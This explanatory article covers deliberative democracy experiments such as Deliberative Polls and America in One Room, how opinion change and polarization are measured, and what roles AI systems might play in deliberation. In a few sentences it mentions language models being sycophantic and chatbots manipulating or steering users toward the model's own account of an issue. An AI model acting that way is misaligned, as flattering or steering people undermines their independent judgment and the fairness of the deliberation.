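# AI in political deliberation, tested against deliberative democracy experiments

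## What political deliberation is for, and the parts AI can play in it

Political deliberation is the weighing of arguments for and against a public course of action, usually in discussion with other people. Deliberative democracy is the view that such weighing, by ordinary citizens as well as legislators, should shape what governments do. For about three decades, political scientists have tested this idea by bringing random samples of citizens together, giving them information and time to talk, and measuring what changes. AI systems are now used in these settings to run the discussion, write a statement the group might agree on, or discuss policy with one person at a time.

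### Considered opinion and polled opinion

In their introduction to a journal issue on deliberation, Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) describe its root idea as people using good information to weigh competing arguments in "mutually civil and diverse discussion". Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has spent much of his career arguing that little of this happens unless somebody organizes it.

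In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation of why voters stay uninformed. One vote among millions almost never decides an election; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million for the chance of this in a United States presidential election. Learning how a pension reform works takes several evenings, so a voter who considers only her own interests won't make the effort. This is usually called rational ignorance. The argument assumes that voters are self-interested, and one who cares about the millions of people the result affects may think the effort worthwhile. Still, most people in large democracies know little about most policy questions, and they answer pollsters anyway. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the answers as "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines".

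Besides lacking information, people rarely hear opposing arguments. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that people mostly talk with others of similar background and politics, and choose news that suits their views. A partisan can hold a firm view for years without meeting a competent case against it. Fishkin (2019) argues in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* that advertisers' techniques of one-sided persuasion work easily on such a public. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had accepted that democracy works this way, with parties competing for votes and manufacturing the "will of the people" in the process.

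Deliberative democrats object because of their views on what makes a decision legitimate. A legitimate decision is one that even people who dislike it have reason to accept. Fishkin and Mansbridge argue that if leaders manufacture the public will they then claim to obey, the link between public will and public policy runs backwards. In the more demanding theories of Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen, a law is legitimate to the extent that free and reasoned debate among equals justifies it to each citizen. The standing objection is that diverse societies will not reach that degree of agreement however long they talk.

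Fishkin's own claim does not require participants to reach consensus. He argues that if a sample represents the population and deliberates under good conditions, it will reach the conclusions the population would reach if it could do the same. An AI system that takes over part of the proceedings becomes one of those conditions, so how it works directly affects whether the sample's conclusions can be extended to the population.

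Even if the inference is sound, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont questions why the sample's verdict should bind a citizen who did not take part. Such a citizen cannot know whether she would have ended up in the majority or the minority. Fishkin and Mansbridge answer that anyone who believes in democracy already takes seriously the decisions of majorities that have not deliberated. That seems right, but a reason to take a verdict seriously is weaker than a reason to obey it, and they leave open how much power such a sample should have.

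### A Deliberative Poll from start to finish

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate. The idea comes from ancient Athens. Fishkin recounts that after the Peloponnesian War, a decree of the Assembly became law only if a randomly selected body approved it after a day of argument. Fishkin devised a modern form, the Deliberative Poll, in 1988, and Stanford University now counts more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. One example is America in One Room, which Fishkin and colleagues held in Dallas in September 2019.

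The organizers first set out the case for and against 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. An advisory committee and experts with opposing views checked the material for balance. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters. In a stratified sample, recruiters draw at random within categories such as age or region so that each category gets its proper share. Before seeing any of the material, the participants rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

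They then received the briefing materials and travelled to Dallas for a weekend, from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunch. The organizers randomly assigned them to groups of about 13, which kept the same members throughout. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. In the small groups, participants discussed the arguments with a trained moderator, who was not allowed to hint at her own position, and agreed on questions for the plenary sessions. There, panels of experts who disagreed with one another answered the questions. Just before leaving, participants confidentially filled in the same questionnaire again. Nobody asked the groups to reach a consensus. The process produces a pair of surveys, one from before the deliberation and one from after. In the Texas polls on electricity that began in 1996, for example, the share of people willing to pay a bit more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent,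 by Fishkin's account.

A citizens' assembly ends with a written report. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD study, reports that assemblies average about 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings, typically spread over many weekends. Deliberative Polls average 226 people and 1.6 days. The assembly averages are based on only six cases. Assembly members hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the policy, and can ask for more witnesses. They then draft recommendations together and vote on them. A minority report often accompanies the main one, and the government replies.

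Česnulaitytė finds the Deliberative Poll rigid by comparison, because participants cannot change the process and do not produce detailed proposals. Fishkin and colleagues see the lack of a joint text as an advantage, because it lets researchers study individual opinions without the influence of pressure to agree with the group. This difference matters for AI because a language model can draft a group's document in seconds, and a well-written document may hide how much disagreement remained.

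### Fishkin's trilemma

Neither format reaches more than a few hundred people. Fishkin has long treated this limit as part of a trilemma between political equality (everyone's view counts the same), participation (most of the population takes part) and deliberation. Familiar institutions achieve two of these but not the third. A Deliberative Poll gives everyone an equal chance of selection and lets those selected deliberate, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. A referendum counts millions of votes equally, but few of the voters have studied the question because of rational ignorance. An open meeting or online forum lets anyone argue at length, but mostly motivated and organized people turn up, so their views count for more than other people's.

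Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a solution in 2004, a national Deliberation Day on which the whole electorate would discuss the issues in small groups, as in a Deliberative Poll. That would take hundreds of thousands of groups, each with a moderator. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants limit even well-funded Deliberative Polls to a few hundred people, whereas with software the cost of one more participant is mainly computing time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask whether AI could ease all three sides of the trilemma at once.

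Cheap AI moderators make it possible to offer everyone a place in a deliberation, but they don't give people more reason to accept. Each voter is still only one among millions, and the Deliberation Day plan included a stipend for those who came. If only enthusiasts take part, AI will have increased the number of participants but made participation less equal.

### Moderator, mediator, advisor

An AI moderator is software that runs a live discussion, such as a video call among ten people about energy policy. On Stanford's online platform, a queue gives each speaker 45 seconds, and the software prompts people who have been silent and intervenes when someone uses uncivil language. The members vote on whether they have covered a proposal well enough to move on. Fixed rules and group votes control most of this process, so "automated moderation" is a better name for it. A language model acting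 as moderator would write its own interventions based on what people had said, such as a summary or a question to someone whose point went unanswered.

An AI mediator works on written opinions. For example, five people might each write a paragraph on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts many statements of their common ground, predicts how each person would rank them, and returns the one that does best across the predicted rankings. The participants criticize it, and the system revises it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues analyse, works roughly this way. Its participants never talk to each other directly.

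An AI advisor is a chatbot that discusses a political question with one person, without other citizens taking part. For example, someone unsure about a carbon tax might ask what it would cost her and raise an objection. The chatbot would answer and bring up a consideration she had not thought of. Tessler and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot could prepare people for a group discussion by countering misinformation or helping them put a position into words. They also warn that the rapport of one-to-one coaching brings added risks of manipulation.

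Researchers also divide the field in other ways. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists moderation, translation, summarization, writing assistance and facilitation. Actual systems also mix functions. A moderator that closes each topic with its own summary does part of a mediator's work. When reading the evidence, it helps to ask how much of the content comes from the machine. When a moderator only allots turns, every argument comes from a participant. A mediator determines the wording of the group's conclusion. An advisor supplies the arguments, and its selection determines which ones a person never hears.

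Findings about one use therefore do not carry over to another. An experiment in which software evened out speaking time has no bearing on whether an AI mediator gives minority views fair weight, and people can approve of a mediator's statement without having learned anything about the policy. Tessler and colleagues set aside the management of live discussion as a separate task. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares the opinion changes that chatbots cause with those in Deliberative Polls on the same questions, carries the related caution that matching changes do not imply the same mechanism. For example, a woman might come to favor public health insurance because a man in her group described losing his coverage, or because a chatbot gave her a list of reasons.

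### Separating deliberation from the passage of time

The simplest way to measure the effect of deliberation is to ask people the same questions before and after they deliberate. Suppose their average support for a proposal rises from 5.0 to 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Deliberation might have caused the rise, but so might a news story, an election campaign, or the thinking that a long questionnaire sets off. To separate these causes, researchers can ask a control group the same questions at about the same times, without having them deliberate. If the control group's average rises from 5.0 to 5.4, outside events and the questionnaire account for roughly 0.4 points of the deliberators' rise, and deliberation for the other 0.6.

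That subtraction is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike. People who give up a long weekend to argue about politics may be more curious than people who only fill in a form, and might have changed their minds more anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who attends from among everyone willing to come. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody has measured. For America in One Room, NORC instead recruited a control group of 844 people separately, from the same national panel as the deliberators. This accounts well for changes in opinion over time, but less well for differences in willingness to take part. The deliberators were randomly assigned to small groups, so comparisons between those groups are more reliable.

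The timing of the first questionnaire also affects what a poll measures, since many participants start reading and talking about the topic once they have accepted the invitation. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe a poll with an extra questionnaire on arrival. Comparing the final answers with the initial interview shows the change over the whole experience, including the preparation at home, while comparing them with the answers on arrival shows only the change over the weekend.

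The comparison group determines what a study of AI in deliberation can show. If people in an AI-run discussion learn more than people who stayed at home, the event as a whole works, but the comparison doesn't separate the software's effect from those of the briefing materials, experts and other participants. To find out what the software contributes, researchers have to assign some groups to it and others to a human moderator or no moderator, and keep everything else the same.

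### Two expectations

Enríquez and colleagues make the hopeful case that language models can prompt people to reflect, summarize thousands of contributions and keep a discussion civil, without reaching conclusions on anyone's behalf. On their view, far more people should then get the benefits that researchers report from human-run deliberation, such as better knowledge, more considered opinions and less hostility between parties.

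The same paper gives reasons to expect worse. Language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. They lean toward Western cultural values, and their summaries often underrepresent minority views. Tessler and colleagues add that a mediator seeking endorsement from a very large group may produce short, bland statements.

These worries concern two different outcomes. Homogenization is a loss of variety in people's opinions or arguments. Steering is a change in people's conclusions caused by the AI's own contributions. A chatbot that moved every user one point in the same direction would steer them all but leave them as far apart as before, while a mediator could reduce a group's varied arguments to one agreeable paragraph without favoring either side. Advocates of deliberation count some convergence as a success, such as when Republicans and Democrats finish a weekend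 of discussion closer together. But if a language model wrote the summaries for that discussion, the two sides may have moved closer because they listened to each other or because both absorbed the model's account of the issue.

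## What experiments with human moderators found

### The first polls in Britain and Denmark

The first Deliberative Poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports how the views of 301 British voters changed. The participants spent about five and a half hours talking in small groups and another five questioning experts and members of Parliament. At the end they answered the same questionnaire that interviewers had given them at home a few weeks before.

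On 35 of the 52 questions, the average answer moved by more than chance would explain. The clearest shift was away from prison. Support for sending more offenders there fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. The Independent, which ran the poll jointly with Channel 4, reported in *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* that the share who thought prison an effective way of preventing crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. Participants also became more protective of suspects' rights, such as the right to stay silent under police questioning. But large majorities still wanted prison life to be tougher, and average support for the death penalty barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79.

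The average stayed flat even though only 58 percent of participants gave exactly the same answer about the death penalty both times, because the changes cancelled out. Some of those who changed their answers may have reconsidered, but others may never have had a firm opinion, since many people answer the same survey question differently from one interview to the next. The poll had no control group, so it is hard to tell how many of the changes came from deliberation.

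The evidence of learning is stronger. Luskin and colleagues asked four true-or-false questions about the legal system, and the average share of correct answers rose from 53.3 to 71.4 percent over the weekend. The share of participants who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. The test was short, however, and scores on one question fell slightly. General knowledge of British politics, such as how often elections must take place, did not improve over the weekend. It had improved by a third interview about ten months later, which suggests that some participants had started to follow politics more closely.

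Denmark held its own Deliberative Poll in August 2000, shortly before a referendum on joining the euro. Hansen and Normann Andersen (2007) report in *How deliberation makes better citizens* that the 364 participants changed their opinions considerably, knew more by the end, and were better able to give reasons for their views. This too was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not randomly decide who deliberated. Such polls usually find significant opinion change. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites Fishkin's count for nine national polls, in which 72 percent of 58 measures of policy attitudes changed significantly.

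### Party divisions in America in One Room

America in One Room did have a control group, and its organizers set out to test whether deliberation brings opposed parties closer. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of Democrats were at one end of the 0-to-10 scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans were at the other. In each party, a majority of all members who took a side also had to be on the same side of the scale as those at the extreme.

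Among the 523 people who completed the event, the average Democrat and the average Republican ended up closer together on 22 of these 26 proposals. The researchers counted the change as significant on 19, and on 20 when they compared it with the change in the control group. Six examples follow, with each party's average support before and after the event.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between them |
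|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
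| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

In all six cases, both parties moved in the same direction. Where the gap between them narrowed, it was because the party whose position was losing support moved further. On the minimum wage, for example, Democrats worried about setting one national figure for places with very different conditions, and their support dropped by two points, while Republicans' support dropped by less than one. Fishkin and colleagues count 21 proposals on which only one party moved toward the middle. A chatbot could therefore also narrow the gap by pushing everyone toward one party's position, provided the other party had further to move.

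On all 26 proposals, participants who started at 0 or 10 moved inward, and their shift was significantly larger than that of control group members who started at the same scores. The control group matters here because people at the end of a scale can only move inward, so a second questionnaire would produce some of this shift by itself.

How much the gap between the parties narrows depends heavily on the choice of questions. Among the 21 less polarized proposals, the parties came significantly closer on only five. *DeliberationBench* reanalyzed 65 proposals from four American polls and found an average narrowing of 0.31 points, compared with a point or more on many of the proposals about immigration and health care. The 65 proposals include those from the 2021 climate poll run by software, and about half concern the design of chatbots, which rarely divides people by party. An AI moderator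 tested on an ordinary mix of topics should not have to match the results for immigration.

Feelings toward the other party also improved. On a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group barely changed. Ratings rose most among participants who had given the most extreme answers about policy. Fishkin and colleagues explain this with the contact hypothesis, the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that hostile groups come to like each other better if they meet as equals, work on a shared task and have the support of an institution. In Dallas, the shared task was agreeing on questions for the experts. If this explanation is right, an AI advisor that people use alone lacks the contact that improved these feelings, even if it teaches them about policy.

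### What remained a year later

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event, and twice more around that year's presidential election. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarized questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). In Dallas, participants had moved left in four of the five policy areas and right on the economy. By July they had moved a long way back toward their old positions, and after subtracting the changes in the control group, the researchers found no clear lasting effect.

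They argue that a Deliberative Poll is still a good way to consult the public. Its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and a government can act on that even if the participants later return to their usual news sources and friends. This reasoning holds for advice to governments, but not for the hope that deliberation will leave citizens with more considered opinions, which is the main promise of offering it to millions of people through AI.

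In October 2020, a year after the weekend, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favored him by 3.8. The gap was surprising because the weekend's effect on participants' policy opinions had mostly gone. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that a "civic awakening" explains it. Compared with the control group, participants followed the campaign more closely, felt more strongly that their political opinions were worth listening to, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. As in Britain, this general knowledge had not risen by the end of the event but had risen ten months later. The differences were greatest among people with middling views, who had been the least engaged.

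The researchers tested the explanation with mediation analysis. This method estimates how much taking part changed an intermediate factor, such as attention to the campaign, and how much that factor changed voting among otherwise similar people. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that passed through that factor. Attention, confidence in one's opinions and general knowledge each helped to explain whether people intended to vote, but not whether they preferred Biden. Leftward movement during the weekend helped to explain support for Biden, but it raised the probability of intending to vote for him by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people with views near the middle.

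That leaves most of the difference unexplained. If everyone chooses one of two candidates, a difference of 24 points in the margin means about 12 points in one candidate's share. The method also assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both the intermediate factor and the vote, which is a strong assumption for political interest. Fishkin and colleagues checked whether the two groups differed from the start. The groups' demographic make-up and party loyalties stayed comparable over the year, and a statistical model fitted to the control group predicted most participants' voting intentions well, except among people with middling views. The difference may well be real, but the evidence comes from one event in an unusual election year, and nobody has explained it well.

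### Information with and without discussion

A Deliberative Poll combines reading, discussion, expert answers and a few days away from home. An AI system may supply only some of these, so it would help to know which of them causes the changes.

Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of discussion separately from that of information in a Deliberative Poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. The topics were expanding the airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing. Everyone filled in a questionnaire between the two discussions, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only received material about it. Discussion changed opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than opinions about the airport, which was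 already a prominent local issue. In Tanzania, Justin Sandefur and colleagues (2022) compared citizens who deliberated about the country's natural gas with others who only received information. Fishkin, who co-authored both studies, and colleagues write that people who only received information showed little or no change of opinion in the two experiments.

These experiments are evidence that a fair leaflet would not do as well as a Deliberative Poll. They are weaker evidence that people need to talk with other citizens to change their opinions, because the people who deliberated also questioned experts. A chatbot gives information to someone sitting alone, as a leaflet does, but it also answers questions and objections, as an expert would. Only experiments with chatbots can show whether that is enough to change opinions.

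Work by the psychologist Ziva Kunda suggests one reason discussion might matter. She distinguished reasoning to defend a conclusion from reasoning to get the right answer, and found that people do more of the second when they expect to justify their judgments to others. A partisan reading a briefing booklet at home can skip the other side's arguments, but she is less likely to if she is about to discuss them with a dozen strangers. If this is right, expecting to give reasons makes people use the information, so information and discussion would work much better together than separately. People don't have to justify themselves to a chatbot in quite the same way, although a chatbot that asked users for their reasons might have some of the same effect.

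In the Manchester poll, Luskin and colleagues used statistics to test whether learning had influenced participants' views. In four of the five policy areas, participants who got all seven of the knowledge questions used in this analysis right at the end had moved further than those who got none right, by about 7 to 10 percent of the length of the scale, and in the same direction as the sample as a whole. The researchers used final knowledge rather than the gain in knowledge because someone who arrives knowing all the answers can't show a gain on a short test, even if she learns a lot. That choice is sensible, but it leaves open the possibility that people who were already well informed were quicker to see the force of the arguments.

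A small group's average initial opinion clearly predicted its members' changes of opinion in only two of the five areas, once the researchers accounted for each person's own starting position. The groups tended to change in similar ways. All 20 became more favorable to tackling social causes of crime, such as parents spending too little time with their children, and 18 of the 20 moved toward the middle on punishment. Because the groups met separately, their local conversations are unlikely to have caused such uniform shifts. They shared the briefing booklet, the experts and the politicians, along with whatever arguments any random group of Britons would have come up with. The people who prepare the common material may therefore influence the outcome more than the moderators do, and a language model that wrote the briefing or answered participants' questions would acquire that influence.

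### Group polarization and the Colorado experiment

According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's law of group polarization, discussion tends to move the members of a group further in the direction the group already leaned. Fishkin and colleagues describe the two causes he proposes. One is an unbalanced pool of arguments. If eight of ten people in a group oppose a new tax, most of the arguments they hear will be against it, and some will be new even to its opponents. The other is social comparison, in which people notice where the rest of the group stands and adjust their position to fit in.

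David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado and published the results in 2007. They formed groups of residents from Boulder, a liberal city, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The groups discussed a treaty on climate change, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. On the whole, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two sets of groups ended up further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

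Advocates of Deliberative Polls can accept this result because the experiment differed from a Deliberative Poll in ways that matter to Sunstein's explanation. The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, and the researchers asked them to try to reach a joint decision. A Deliberative Poll mixes people at random, provides arguments for both sides, and takes no votes or shows of hands, so participants never have to reveal their final position to the group. These differences should weaken both causes Sunstein proposes, but might not eliminate them, because a random sample can also lean heavily to one side of an issue.

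### Evidence from 21 Deliberative Polls

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested whether these distortions do disappear, using data from 21 Deliberative Polls with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether opinions in the group became more alike, whether the group's average moved toward the nearer end of the scale, and whether it moved toward the initial views of the group's more advantaged members, meaning men or people with above-median education or income. They call this last pattern domination.

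Opinions became more alike in 59.5 percent of the cases, but the effect was tiny. The spread within a group fell by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. *DeliberationBench* reports the same fall in spread for the American polls it reanalyzed. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45.4 percent of the cases, so moderation was slightly more common than polarization. They moved toward the views of the advantaged in 45 to 49 percent of the cases, depending on the kind of advantage. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

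The average participant's answer moved by about a fifth of the scale, so people were not simply sticking to their opinions. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing arguments, because conformity and deference would have produced a much stronger pattern.

This is good evidence that a well-run discussion need not have the effects that Sunstein describes. It is weaker evidence about individual issues, because averages near zero can hide opposite patterns. In Manchester, for example, all 20 groups moved further in the direction they already leaned on the social causes of crime, and opinions became more alike in 17 of them. Taken alone, that issue looks like a clear case of group polarization. On punishment, most groups became more moderate, and opinions became more alike in only five. An average over both issues would show very little of either pattern.

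A pattern close to zero doesn't necessarily mean good reasoning, either. Luskin and colleagues define a distortion as a move away from what a person would think with unlimited information and time to reflect, which nobody can observe. They argue that some forces in ordinary life, such as partisan news, make opinions more extreme than they would be on full consideration, while others, such as lack of interest, keep them too close to the middle. Good deliberation would undo both, so it would make people more extreme about half the time and less extreme the other half. That is plausible, but random changes of opinion would also produce a nearly even split. The test can detect a discussion dominated by social pressure, but passing it doesn't show that the discussion was good, so it is a low standard for an AI moderator.

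The measure of domination captures only where the group ended up. It doesn't measure who spoke or whose points the others took up. But a 2009 dissertation by Alice Siu, a co-author of the America in One Room papers, found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants in Deliberative Polls spoke for about the same amount of time.

Luskin and colleagues suggest that Deliberative Polls do better than other formats because they assign participants to groups at random, ban interim votes, and don't ask for a joint decision. They admit that there is little systematic evidence on the effects of individual design features. Their point about joint decisions still matters for AI mediators, which give groups that kind of task.

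### Who attends and who does the measuring

The evidence is weakest on whether the people who attend represent the population. In Britain, interviewers questioned 869 people, and 301 of them came to the event in Manchester. Luskin and colleagues found significant differences between those who came and those who stayed at home on only 14 of 102 questions, but several of these concerned knowledge. On five of the eight factual questions, participants were already 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer before the event. In their later analysis of 21 polls, Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that the people Deliberative Polls tend to miss include those with little education and those with little interest in the topic. Evidence about these two groups would be especially useful for judging whether deliberation could work for a whole population.

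Fishkin and colleagues found that the participants in America in One Room closely matched the control group. The two groups did about equally well on five of seven questions of general political knowledge, but differed on the other two. They were equally inclined to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons.

The control groups also only answered surveys, so comparing participants with them can't separate the effects of deliberation from those of being flown to Dallas, treated as someone whose opinion counts and filmed for television. Participants may have guessed that the organizers hoped they would reconsider, and answered accordingly. A better control group would spend an equally pleasant weekend discussing something unrelated. That would be very expensive in a hotel but would cost almost nothing in a study of chatbots, so research on AI could easily end up with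 better-controlled experiments than the human-moderated ones it is compared with.

Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin, who invented it, co-wrote the British, American and 21-poll analyses. He and his colleagues report that over 90 percent of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but that figure comes from the organizers' own exit survey. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and the follow-up paper reports a finding unfavorable to the method, that the opinion changes faded. Other researchers have also worked with the data. Sanders, a political scientist at the University of Essex, concluded from a 2009 EU-wide poll that deliberation does change opinions, although he belonged to the research group behind that project. Few people outside the circle of organizers have designed and run a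 full Deliberative Poll to see whether it fails.

The evidence on efficacy and trust is patchier than that on knowledge and opinion. In America in One Room, political efficacy, the feeling that one can understand and influence politics, rose and remained higher ten months later. Fishkin and colleagues found that it helped explain who intended to vote, but not who later reported having voted. *Deliberative mini publics as learning schools for democracy*, a study of a Polish citizens' assembly on energy poverty, reports gains in efficacy, political interest and support for mini-publics. It also reports that participants felt better informed, which doesn't show that they would score better on a test. On trust, Fishkin and colleagues cite a Deliberative Poll in Northern Ireland after which Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy. Trust in government, as opposed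 to trust between citizens, may depend less on the discussion than on whether officials act on the results.

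## How the effects of deliberation are measured

Two researchers can analyze the same questionnaires and correctly report opposite results, one that deliberation brought people together and the other that it drove them apart. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, of which about half reported an increase in polarization and half a decrease. It also cites a list of nine definitions of polarization. Some of the conflict comes from real differences between groups, such as those in the Colorado experiment and those in a Deliberative Poll, but some of it may come from measuring different things.

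### Six people and three outcomes

Suppose six people rate their support for replacing coal power with wind power from 0 to 10. The three supporters of party one answer 0, 2 and 4, and the three supporters of party two answer 6, 8 and 10. All six then deliberate and answer again. The table gives three possible outcomes, with the six people always in the same order.

| | Party one | Party two | Average | Spread | Partisan gap | Kendall's tau |
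|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 3.42 | 6 | |
| Outcome A | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 2.16 | 4 | 1 |
| Outcome B | 4, 0, 2 | 10, 6, 8 | 5 | 3.42 | 6 | 0.47 |
| Outcome C | 0, 0, 9 | 10, 10, 1 | 5 | 4.69 | 4 | 0.47 |

Subtracting the control group's movement from the deliberators' gives the net opinion change:

net opinion change = (deliberators' average after − before) − (control group's average after − before)

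A positive value means a net move toward the upper end of the scale, which is neither good nor bad in itself. If the control group's average stayed the same, net opinion change is zero in all three outcomes, even though one person in outcome C moved nine points. A study that reported only this measure would find that deliberation had no effect.

The spread is the standard deviation of the answers:

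spread = √(sum of (each answer − average)² ÷ number of people)

The spread is 0 when everyone gives the same answer. Its maximum on this scale is 5, when half the people answer 0 and the other half answer 10. Many papers instead report the variance, which is the square of the spread. In outcome A the spread falls by 37 percent and the variance by 60 percent, so a reader comparing two studies needs to check which measure each study used.

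The partisan gap is the distance between the parties' averages:

partisan gap = |average of party one − average of party two|

It falls from 6 to 4 in both outcome A and outcome C, but the spread falls in A and rises in C. When the two parties are the same size, the measures are related as follows:

variance = (gap ÷ 2)² + average variance within the parties

Before the discussion, the part of the variance due to the gap between the parties is 9, and the variance within the parties is 2.67. In outcome A, these shrink to 4 and 0.67. In outcome C, the part due to the gap also shrinks to 4, but the variance within the parties rises to 18, because one member of each party has switched sides and everyone else has moved to an end of the scale. Party membership is now a weaker predictor of a person's opinion. This is depolarization in the sense of a smaller partisan gap, but the six people disagree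 more than before. Only outcome A combines depolarization with homogenization of opinions.

The measured effect also depends on whose answers are compared. If researchers studying AI moderators compared answers only within each discussion group, they would miss a change like the one in Colorado, where the liberal and conservative groups moved further apart.

### Who changed places with whom

In outcome B, the group contains exactly the same answers as before, but every person has given a different one. Measures of the overall distribution can't detect this. Goyal and colleagues therefore measure opinion mixing with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares people two at a time:

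tau = (pairs in the same order as before − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Six people make 15 pairs. In outcome B, 11 pairs keep their order and 4 reverse it, so tau is 7 ÷ 15, or 0.47. A value of 1 means that every pair kept its order, and 0 means that as many pairs reversed their order as kept it. Lower values mean more mixing. Tau stays at 1 if everyone moves two points to the right, or if everyone moves halfway toward the average.

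Many people give the same whole number, so the method needs a rule for ties. Goyal and colleagues add a tiny random amount to each person's answer. They use the same amount before and after deliberation, so two people who tie both times don't count as having changed places. In outcome C, two pairs tie only afterwards, so tau is 0.33, 0.47 or 0.60 depending on the random amounts. The table gives the middle value. This randomness hardly matters with thousands of participants.

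Goyal and colleagues argue that mixing is a better sign of real reconsideration than convergence. If everyone moves toward the average by the same proportion, they may just be conforming, whereas people who change places have probably responded to the arguments in different ways. That is reasonable, but people also change places when they answer carelessly. In the two large online polls where Goyal and colleagues measured mixing, even the control groups had median taus of only 0.30 and 0.39. A tau of 0.47 is therefore no evidence of deliberation until researchers compare it with the tau for people who simply fill in the questionnaire twice. Even with that comparison, a long event might tire participants and make their last answers more random.

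The same caution applies to "stance softening", which Goyal and colleagues define as the correlation between people's starting answers and their changes, with the sign reversed. A high value means that people who started high tended to come down and people who started low tended to go up. It is 0.98 in outcome A, as expected, but it is also 0.41 in outcome B and 0.36 in outcome C, where the spread stayed the same or grew. Two sets of random answers would give about 0.71, so only the excess over a control group is informative.

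### Knowledge

A knowledge score is the share of factual questions that a person answers correctly:

knowledge score = correct answers ÷ questions asked

If the six people each answer five questions about energy and get 12 of the 30 right before the discussion and 18 afterwards, their average score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. As with opinions, researchers should subtract any rise in a control group, because its members may look up the answers after the first interview.

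List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, report an average rise of 0.22 across seven such tests from Deliberative Polls. The gain was larger for revenue sharing in New Haven than for better-known issues such as the future of the British monarchy. They point out that comparing the tests this way assumes the questions were equally hard. The format also matters, since someone who guesses on every true-or-false question will get about half right.

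Knowing the arguments, or how other people live, may matter more for deliberation than knowing facts, but it is much harder to test. List and colleagues use factual knowledge as a stand-in, because people who know more of one kind usually know more of the others. An AI advisor could weaken that connection. If it gave users the facts being tested, their scores would rise even if they understood the other side no better.

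### Agreement about the terms of a disagreement

A scale from 0 to 10 suits a single proposal, but governments often choose among several. Suppose the six people also rank coal, gas and wind as sources of electricity. The two least keen on replacing coal rank coal first, then gas, then wind. The two in the middle rank gas first, then wind, then coal. The two most keen on replacing coal rank wind first, then coal, then gas, because they believe gas is the dirtiest of the three. The group prefers coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal, each by four votes to two.

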